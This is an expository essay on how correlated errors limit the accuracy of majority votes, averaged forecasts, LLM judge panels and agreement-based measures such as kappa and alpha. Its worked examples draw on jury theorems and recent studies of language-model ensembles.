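With the same p and ρ, the majority's accuracy can vary widely depending on how errors bunch together. If every question with any errors had either one or three, the majority would be right 82.6% of the time, which is better than if the votes were independent. If every such question had two or three errors, the majority would be right 57.4% of the time. Kaniovski finds such limits by linear programming, which finds the highest and lowest values that a set of constraints permits. For three voters who are each 75% accurate, with a ρ of 0.2, the limits are 90% and 70%. Kaniovski also describes a family of arrangements in which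 correlation doesn't affect the majority's accuracy.

If the error rates are known and are the same for true and false claims, a measured error correlation ρ is enough to calculate how strongly one checker's agreement supports an answer to a yes-or-no question. To determine how reliable a majority is, an observer also needs to know how often several voters fail on the same question, or why they do.

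### Jurors who all see the same evidence

Dietrich and List start from the cause of the correlation, which is the evidence that all the jurors share, such as a witness's testimony or the defendant's nervous smile.

The ideal vote on a body of evidence is the one a perfect reasoner would cast after weighing that evidence without knowing the truth. Dietrich and List suggest that this reasoner might start with a prior probability of guilt, update it on the evidence, and vote to convict only if the updated probability leaves no reasonable doubt. The evidence is misleading if the ideal vote is wrong, as with the stray hair at the crime scene.

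The model makes three assumptions:

- **Common signal:** the truth affects the votes only through the evidence.
- **Competence:** given the evidence, each juror has the same probability, above 1/2, of casting the ideal vote. This probability can be 0.95 for overwhelming evidence and 0.55 for sparse or ambiguous evidence.
- **Independence:** given the evidence, one juror's vote tells nothing more about another's. Jurors can still disagree, because they may interpret the same smile differently or fail to notice it.

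Condorcet's argument now applies to the ideal vote, the one the evidence supports, instead of the correct vote. As the jury grows, the share of jurors who cast the ideal vote converges to a value above one half, so the majority almost certainly casts it too. The ideal vote is correct only when the evidence is not misleading, so the majority's accuracy converges to the probability of that. Adding jurors corrects only mistakes in reading the evidence.

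Suppose that the evidence is misleading in 20% of cases and that each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A juror can be right by reading sound evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, so individual accuracy is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose all jurors see the same evidence, which points to the right verdict 80% of the time, and each independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. Each juror is then right in 68% of cases. A majority of three reads the evidence correctly 89.6% of the time and is right in 73.8% of cases. A majority of nine is right in 78.8% of cases, and no jury of any size can exceed 80%, because the evidence is misleading in the other 20%. If nine jurors were each 68% accurate but their errors were independent, their majority would be right in 87.5% of cases.

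Better jurors do not raise the jury's maximum accuracy, which is 80% here because the evidence points to the wrong verdict in 20% of cases. If every juror read the evidence perfectly, one juror would be 80% accurate and adding more would not improve the verdict. Jurors who read it correctly only 55% of the time would each be right in 53% of cases, but the majority vote of a large enough jury would also approach 80%. A large jury therefore helps most when the evidence is good but hard to interpret.

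The ceiling also limits what an observer can learn from a unanimous vote. If evidence misleads as often for guilty defendants as for innocent ones, the likelihood ratios in the worked case are:

| Guilty votes, with none for innocence | Shared evidence | Independent jurors, 68% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Limit as votes increase | 4 | No limit |

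Three unanimous votes already provide most of the evidence that any number of votes could. An observer who started at even odds could never become more than 80% confident of guilt, however many jurors voted to convict. The size of the majority also doesn't reveal whether the evidence is misleading, because in a large jury of this kind about 80% of the jurors agree on a verdict either way.

Dietrich and List contrast this with a jury whose members each obtain a separate item of evidence, for instance by viewing the crime scene from different positions. If those items were independent and unlimited in number, Condorcet's theorem would apply. Real courts are closer to the shared-evidence model, partly because the law forbids jurors to use information from outside the courtroom. Other predictors can also share evidence, such as language models that learned about a subject from the same few reports.

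### Competence and independence rarely hold together

The jurors in the worked case meet each of Condorcet's main assumptions, accuracy above one half and independent votes, but never both at once. Across all cases they are 68% accurate, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.26. Once the evidence is fixed, their votes are independent, but each juror is right 80% of the time if the evidence is not misleading and only 20% if it is.

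Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this is a general problem. Whether voters are competent depends on which questions they face. Over a broad class of questions, such as all criminal trials, it is reasonable to assume that jurors are right more often than not. But then independence fails, because the evidence is more misleading in some trials than in others. Someone who learned that 99 of 100 jurors had got a case wrong would rightly expect the next juror to get it wrong too.

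The observer could instead consider one particular trial and hold fixed everything that might influence several jurors, including the evidence, the deliberation and the temperature of the room. Their votes are then plausibly independent, but nobody can know that the jurors are competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong on this trial. That depends on whether the circumstances are misleading, which the observer can't tell without already knowing the truth. A lopsided vote doesn't help because, as Dietrich points out, it suggests only that the jurors' accuracy on this question is either very high or very low.

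Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. They respond with a theorem that allows for misleading questions. It still assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed, but instead of assuming that voters are competent on every question, it assumes only that they tend to be competent. Voters may do badly on some questions, but an accuracy above 1/2 by any given amount must be at least as common as an accuracy below 1/2 by the same amount. For example, an accuracy of 70% must be at least as common as one of 30%.

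Under these assumptions, a majority vote in a larger group is always at least as reliable as one in a smaller group, but it doesn't approach certainty unless voters are better than chance on every question. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Dietrich and List's jurors, who are 80% accurate in four cases out of five and 20% accurate in the fifth, satisfy these assumptions and have a limit of 80%.

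Correlation therefore doesn't always make extra voters useless, despite the pessimistic examples. If it is mild, they can help a lot. The table compares groups whose members are all 70% accurate, using the beta-binomial model for the rows where difficulty varies.

| Source of correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Varying difficulty, ρ = 0.05 | 77.2% | 85.9% | 96.5% |
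| Varying difficulty, ρ = 0.4 | 72.2% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| Opinion leader, ρ = 0.4 | 72.6% | 71.5% | 70% |

At a ρ of 0.05, nine voters provide most of the gain that independent voters would. At 0.4, going from three voters to an unlimited number adds less than three percentage points when difficulty varies. With an opinion leader, the majority becomes less accurate as the number of followers grows, because a small group sometimes overrules a mistaken leader by chance, but a large one almost never does. The followers violate the tendency to competence because each is right only 26% of the time when the leader is wrong, 24 points below one half, and there are no questions on which their accuracy is 24 points above it. When the leader is right, each follower is right 89% of the time.

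Ladha reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from an observer's point of view. According to Dietrich, Ladha assumed that the observer knows nothing that distinguishes one voter from another, so swapping any two leaves every probability unchanged. Under some further technical conditions, the majority is then more likely to be right than an individual. But except in extreme cases, the observer never becomes certain that the majority is right, however many people vote.

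In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proves that a suitably chosen voting rule will converge on the right answer as the population grows, even when voters are significantly correlated, as long as the average covariance between them becomes small. This could happen if people influence only a few neighbours, since most pairs in a large population would then be almost uncorrelated. The average covariance would not become small if every new voter relied on the same source as everyone else.

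It is hard to keep finding new sources of independent evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. These tests may not be independent, because something in the patient's physiology could make all of them unreliable. Even a thousand tests might then agree on the wrong diagnosis.

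## How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

A panel whose members tend to make the same mistakes is worth fewer independent opinions than it has members. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, n_eff, the number of independent predictors whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Researchers first applied the measure to numerical estimates, such as temperatures or approval ratings, and now also apply it to right-or-wrong answers.

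### From correlation to effective sample size

Suppose that k predictors estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each of the k errors pairs with k − 1 others. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

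variance of the average = (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, n_eff equals k, and if ρ is 1, n_eff is 1 however large the panel. For ρ between 0 and 1, n_eff rises towards 1/ρ as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

| ρ | 10 predictors | 100 predictors | 10,000 predictors | Limit, 1/ρ |
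|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.96 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When some pairs correlate more than others, the average correlation can stand in for ρ, provided that the errors have equal variances.

The denominator, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish set it out in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. People in the same village tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from 20 interviews in each of 50 villages than from 1,000 interviews spread across the country. If answers within a village correlate at 0.05, the denominator is 1.95, and the 1,000 village interviews are worth about 513 independent ones.

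Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied the same reasoning to sources such as experts. They focused mainly on estimates whose errors jointly follow a normal distribution. In that case, a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and the upper limit on that number is often very low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a note in the same journal, offers an intuition for this result, which its subtitle calls surprising.

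n_eff matches the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, which can differ between panels with the same ρ, as the previous section showed.

### Ten thousand simulated residents

Suppose the council prompts its model as 10,000 residents, each of whom rates the lift scheme from 0 to 100. Each simulated resident's error is the difference between that rating and the one a real resident of the same description would give. Say the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at only 0.05. A small correlation like this could arise if the wording of each proposal nudges every persona slightly in the same direction, upwards for some proposals and downwards for others. Then

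n_eff = 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.05) ≈ 20.

If the 10,000 errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but with a correlation of 0.05 it is 4.5 points. An analyst who assumed independence would report a 95% margin of about ±0.4 points, when the correct margin is nearly ±9. The first 100 personas bring the standard deviation down to 4.9 points, so the other 9,900 reduce it by less than half a point.

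The council could not detect the problem by inspecting the ratings. On any one proposal, the nudge shifts all 10,000 ratings together, and they scatter around the shifted average almost as widely as independent ratings would. Estimating ρ requires comparing simulated ratings with real ones on many proposals.

Now suppose that the simulated residents are also 10 points too favourable on every proposal. Because this bias is constant, ρ is still 0.05 and n_eff is still 20. The bias does appear in the mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between estimate and truth:

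mean squared error = bias² + σ² / n_eff.

Here the mean squared error is 100 + 20, or 120, so the typical error is about 11 points. Making all 10,000 personas independent would only reduce it to about 10 points. n_eff therefore measures how much of the random error averaging can remove, but averaging does not reduce a bias that every member shares.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much error remains after averaging repeated answers from one model. They collected up to 30 answers per problem from each of ten models on 529 Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. A model's answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 0.75 orders of magnitude, but their centre typically missed the reference value by about two orders of magnitude. These misses accounted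 for about 87% of the squared error, so even averaging unlimited answers could have removed only about 13%. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error from 1.84 orders of magnitude to 1.71.

Unlike the constant 10 points in the lift example, these misses varied from question to question, so they raised ρ. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, which made five answers from one model worth between 1.04 and 1.32 independent ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the answers spread out by a further 30% to 70%, but accuracy barely changed. Averaging the answers of five small models from different developers helped more. The average had an error about a quarter lower than the typical model's, and lower than the best model's.

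### What diversity does

Machine-learning researchers call a set of models whose answers are combined an ensemble, and often say that a good ensemble needs diversity. Two identities make that claim exact for averages.

Ueda and Nakano published the first, the bias-variance-covariance decomposition, in 1996. As *DICE* (2021), a paper on training diverse neural networks, presents it, the mean squared error of an average of k members is

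(average bias)² + (average variance) / k + (1 − 1/k) × (average covariance).

A member's bias is its average error over repeated training runs, its variance is how much its predictions vary between runs, and the covariance of two members is how much their predictions vary together. If every member has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the last two terms add up to σ²/n_eff, which gives the formula used for the simulated residents.

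The identity separates the ways a new member can help. Having more members shrinks the variance term. A member whose errors are only weakly correlated with the others' lowers the average covariance. Because the biases are averaged before squaring, a thermometer that reads two degrees low can offset one that reads two degrees high, while another thermometer from the faulty batch would leave the bias unchanged.

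The second identity is the ambiguity decomposition, and it holds for every single question. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used the word ambiguity for the disagreement among an ensemble's members. In words,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average spread,

where the spread of a forecast is its squared distance from the average forecast. To see why, split each forecast's error into two parts, its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth. Squaring the error produces both squares and a cross term, and the cross terms cancel because distances from an average add up to zero.

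Suppose three forecasters predict 10, 12 and 14, and the truth is 20. Their squared errors are 100, 64 and 36, which average 66.7. The average forecast is 12, and the squared distances of the three forecasts from it are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.7. The squared error of the average forecast is 66.7 − 2.7, or 64, which matches (20 − 12)².

| Forecasts | Truth | Average squared error | Average spread | Squared error of the average |
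|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 20 | 66.7 | 2.7 | 64 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 6, 22, 29 | 20 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same forecasts, but their average is exactly right in one and far off in the other. The spread depends only on the forecasts, while the average squared error also depends on the true value. Close agreement therefore shows only that the average is about as wrong as its members, which may be a lot or a little. For this reason, Krogh and Vedelsby combined ambiguity with cross-validation, which tests models on cases with known answers, to estimate an ensemble's error.

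In the third row, the forecasters are individually worse and disagree widely, but their errors happen to cancel. Disagreement is not good in itself, however. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended both identities to several other ways of scoring predictions and concluded that more diversity lowers expected error only if bias and variance stay fixed. In one of its tests, ensembles of small neural networks trained to read handwritten digits were more diverse than ensembles of larger networks but made more errors, because the individual small networks were much weaker.

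Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same trade-off in language models. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and had each panel vote on hard multiple-choice questions. On average, the majority was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member, since two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Chen then held quality roughly constant by comparing three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, and their vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. That advantage shrank to an insignificant 2 points on a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated.

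Majority votes have no counterpart to the ambiguity decomposition. Wood and colleagues prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, no formula based on disagreement alone can give the gain from combining them. For example, a two-to-one vote on a yes-or-no question has the same disagreement whichever side is right. If the majority is right, voting lowers the error rate from the members' average of 1/3 to 0. If the majority is wrong, voting raises it from 2/3 to 1.

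### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other language models, and some use a panel of these judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes cancelled out in a panel of nine models released in 2024 or 2025 by seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

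The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

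On MNLI, the nine judges had error rates between 28% and 36%. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, so the panel was worth n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. With the same average correlation, five judges would have been worth about 2, and no number of judges could have been worth more than 2.6.

Kohli then simulated how the panel would have done if the same nine judges had voted independently. Each simulated judge kept its own biases, such as reporting contradictions that were not there, and did worse on questions that divided the human annotators. The table also includes RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two replies to a request.

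| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation, ρ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| n_eff of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. Without an answer key, users can't tell which judge is best, so a panel may still be a sensible choice. But its accuracy is far below what nine independent judges would reach.

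Agreement among all nine judges was roughly as convincing as agreement among three independent ones. The nine gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and that label was right on 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong about one time in 5,000. On a yes-or-no question, three independent judges with the same average accuracy would be right about 90% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge dissented.

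On 51 questions, every judge was wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. The judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these questions and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

Some of this overlap must come from questions that are hard for everybody, and 36 of the 51 were among the third that divided people most. In Kohli's simulation, which allows for this, difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. But the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the remaining gap shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to where the models fail together. Even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff was only 2.67. The gap doesn't show that the models inherited their mistakes from a common source, because a question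 that is easy for people can be hard for every language model.

Kohli also estimated n_eff for panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 on each question, and got between 4.0 and 5.8. Labels drawn this way are independent within each question, so they correlate only because some questions divide people more than others. That alone reduced a human panel's effective size to about half its nominal size, while the language model panel's effective size was about a quarter of its nominal size.

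Kohli also tried combining the votes with the Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy. At best, these closed 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

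### Bigger panels and other targets

Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the exercise on the same three datasets with 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found an n_eff between 1.97 and 2.23, no higher than for Kohli's nine judges. Two other panels gave similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges that labelled shopping data, which gives an n_eff of about 2.6. In *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations among 13 judges averaged 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limits a panel of any size to about 2.0 effective judges on the first two and 1.4 on the third.

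The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, so a panel with a low n_eff can still be useful. Its 21 judges included some of the same models run with different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Li and colleagues also show that the answer depends on what the panel is for. Counting each judge as right or wrong doesn't account for the fact that people disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel meant to represent them should split its votes in about those proportions. By this standard, the votes of the 32 judges were as close to the full set of human labels as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise the figure to no more than 4.0. This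 kind of measure, which is similar to estimating how many respondents a survey simulator is worth, includes shared bias as well as random error.

Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less with the rest. In all eight comparisons, they found a swap that made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

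### When every member is wrong

Some systems try to pick the member that is right instead of averaging or voting. A router chooses a model for each question, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Chen studied how such systems are limited by the co-failure rate β, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. Any method that chooses one of the members' answers, including a majority vote, must be wrong on those questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Only a method that can write a new answer might exceed this limit.

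Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems and all failed on 17 of those, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was right on 83.6%. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised that to 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points. Any smaller panel chosen from these models would have failed together on at least those 17 problems.

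The limit is hard to reach. On a separate pool of 15 models, Chen tested four routers that had to choose a model based on the wording of the question. The best router captured 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Another, itself a language model, sent every question to the single best model.

Average ρ cannot reveal β, just as it cannot settle how accurate a majority is. Chen's proof uses three models that are each wrong on half of all questions, with every pair wrong together on a quarter, so that ρ is 0 for every pair. Two panels, each with models X, Y and Z, both fit that description:

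| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | Y and Z | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | X and Y | Z |

In panel A, at least one member is right on every question, so β is 0. In panel B, all three members are wrong on question 1 of the four, so β is 25%. A low β does not guarantee a good vote either. With panel A, a perfect router would get all four questions right, but a majority vote would get only question 1 right. With panel B, the router and the vote would each get three right.

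An analyst who estimates β from pairwise correlations must therefore make an assumption about how larger groups fail. Chen used a standard one, the single-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each model a hidden score on each problem, which combines a part shared by all the models with a part specific to that model. Both parts follow bell curves, and the model fails if its score is too low. When fitted to the models' error rates and pairwise overlaps, the copula predicts that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, or about 7 of the 330. They all failed on 17, about 2.5 times as many as predicted (90% interval, 1.7 to 3.4 times). Fitting every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

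The prediction was accurate for two models but increasingly too low as Chen enlarged the pool, as we would expect if every model fails on the same few problems. Suppose that every model fails on 5% of problems, and that on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of problems and five models on 5.03%, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. Yet ρ is only 0.17, which looks like mild dependence. In the bell-curve model, by contrast, β falls towards zero as the pool grows, because some model eventually gets each problem right by chance.

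Whether such a floor appears depends on the form of the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that Chen could compare. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will probably guess the right letter by chance, though no voter or router could identify which. Chen then gave 18 models the same questions without the options, and all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a β of 12.7%. Five language models graded these answers by majority vote. Counting an answer as right if any one grader accepted it reduced β to 3.8%, and requiring all five to accept it raised β to 24.1%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

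An error in the answer key can also look like a shared failure, because every competent model is marked wrong on the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič found implausible reference values among their Fermi problems, including one that put a person's number of ancestors at 2 × 10⁹⁰. When they excluded the 27% of problems where the models' typical answer was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41. All ten models still erred in the same direction on 19% of the remaining problems. If their errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, that would have happened on about 0.2% of problems.

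## Can agreement between raters show that they are right?

Researchers often build an answer key by asking several people to label the same items. Because nobody knows the right labels in advance, researchers judge the raters by how well they agree with each other. Since the 1950s, statisticians have devised coefficients that correct for agreement by chance, and methods that try to estimate accuracy from agreement. How much we can trust these coefficients and methods depends on the errors the raters share.

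### Kappa and alpha

Raters sometimes match by luck. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two people who label items at random will match half the time if there are two labels, but only a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is very common. If both raters call 95% of utterances statements and the rest requests, they would match on 90.5% of utterances even if they picked the requests at random. Agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent.

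Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One rater labels 30 of the 100 as statements and the other labels 40, so expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 54%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.35.

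Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four. Their 20 marks include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two of these marks picked at random would differ 44.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.10, even though Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items.

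Alpha pools the raters' marks, so differences in how often raters use a label lower it, whereas kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rates. Alpha also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For four observers who rated items from 1 to 5, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.85 if larger mismatches count more.

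Both coefficients remove the matches that would occur if raters paid no attention to the items. Raters who misread the same items in the same way are paying attention, so their shared mistakes count as genuine agreement. To see how much this matters, suppose that the true answers are evenly split between yes and no, and that two raters have the same error rate e on both kinds of question. Each then says yes half the time, expected agreement is 50%, and

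κ = (1 − 2e)² + 4e(1 − e)ρ.

The squared term comes from the raters' accuracy, and the ρ term from their correlated errors. For raters who are 70% accurate, kappa is 0.16 + 0.84ρ. It is 0.16 if their errors are independent and 0.83 if they correlate at 0.8, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases.

Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for kappa in computational linguistics. The 70% accurate pair with correlated errors would pass easily, while two raters who are each 90% accurate and err independently would fail with a kappa of 0.64.

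Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that high agreement after correction for chance is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels. It is not sufficient because two raters who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. They also describe a less extreme case in which annotators marking names in text tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed in error.

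Accurate raters can have a low kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, because kappa falls when one answer is rare. Two independent raters who are each 90% accurate have a kappa of 0.64 if yes and no are equally common among the true answers, but only 0.25 if 95% of the true answers are yes. Passonneau and Carpenter collected labels from up to 25 people for each of many uses of a word and combined them with a statistical model. They obtained confident labels for most of these uses, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

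### Why reliability only limits validity

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, which Artstein and Poesio call a prerequisite for validity but no guarantee of it, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, turns the prerequisite into an inequality. It splits an observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + random error.

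The "true" score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Validity can be expressed as the correlation between observed scores and the quantity that the test should measure. Random error doesn't correlate with that quantity, so any correlation must come through the true score, and

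validity = √reliability × (correlation between the true score and the target).

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 has a validity of at most 0.9.

This is only an upper limit because the "true score" is whatever the test measures consistently, including any consistent error. In a room at 20 degrees, the true score of a thermometer from the faulty batch is 22. Head size can be measured with a tape very repeatably, so if it were used as a chemistry test, the limit on its validity would be close to 1, but its actual validity would presumably be close to 0.

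Shared errors also distort the limit itself. Nobody can repeat a test endlessly, so researchers usually estimate reliability from the correlation between two versions of the test or two raters. That works if the random errors in the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the correlation is

(variance of true scores + covariance of errors) / variance of observed scores.

Suppose true scores and errors each have a variance of 50. The reliability is 0.5, so validity can be at most 0.71. If the two raters' errors correlate at 0.8, the errors have a covariance of 40 and the raters' scores correlate at 0.9. A researcher who mistook this correlation for the reliability would put the limit on validity at 0.95.

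The same thing happens with the yes-or-no raters. When true answers are evenly split and errors are symmetric, a rater's validity is 1 − 2e, or 0.4 at 70% accuracy. Two such raters with independent errors have a kappa of 0.16, the square of their validity. If their errors correlate at ρ = 0.8, kappa rises to 0.83 and its square root to 0.91, but each rater's validity is still 0.4.

Even highly accurate labels may not be valid for a particular use. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a 10,000-patient study of whether a new drug causes a side effect, with automated annotators reading the medical notes. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale. An annotator that made random errors 15% of the time led to an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate, but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others.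 Its labels led to an estimate of 0.37, making the drug look much safer than it was. An additional annotator with the same bias would agree closely with this one and lead to much the same wrong estimate.

### Agreement produced by a shared method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two measurements agree because of what they measure or because of how they measure it. Their paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treats reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods as similar as possible, and validity is that agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

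For example, two questionnaires may agree partly because some people tick "agree" whatever the statement, or want to make a good impression. Repeating the questionnaire, or writing a second one in the same style, does not remove these biases. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.

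Suppose researchers measure residents' support for the lift scheme and their trust in the council, both by questionnaire and by behaviour at public meetings. If support and trust correlate at 0.6 on the questionnaire, but support on the questionnaire correlates at only 0.3 with support at meetings, the questionnaire itself is probably producing much of the 0.6 correlation. Support and trust might also really be related, but then support on the questionnaire should correlate with trust at meetings too.

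Asking one language model for expert advice and then for residents' opinions is closer to repeating a questionnaire than to changing the method. Although the roles differ, both sets of answers come from the same training and the same way of turning a prompt into text.

### Two explanations for the same answers

When no second method is available, researchers may still try to work out accuracy from the raters' answers alone. With two raters this is impossible without an assumption about their errors. The 70% accurate raters whose errors correlate at 0.8 agree on 91.6% of questions. So do two independent raters who are each 95.6% accurate, since 0.956² + 0.044² is also 0.916. With evenly split true answers and symmetric errors, every observable figure is the same:

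| | Independent, 95.6% accurate | ρ = 0.8, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Both say no | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| One says yes, the other no | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| **Right when they agree** | **99.8%** | **71.8%** |

Asking the two raters more questions would only measure the first three rows more precisely. An observer who assumes the raters' errors are independent would expect about one in 500 of their shared answers to be wrong, but more than one in four could be.

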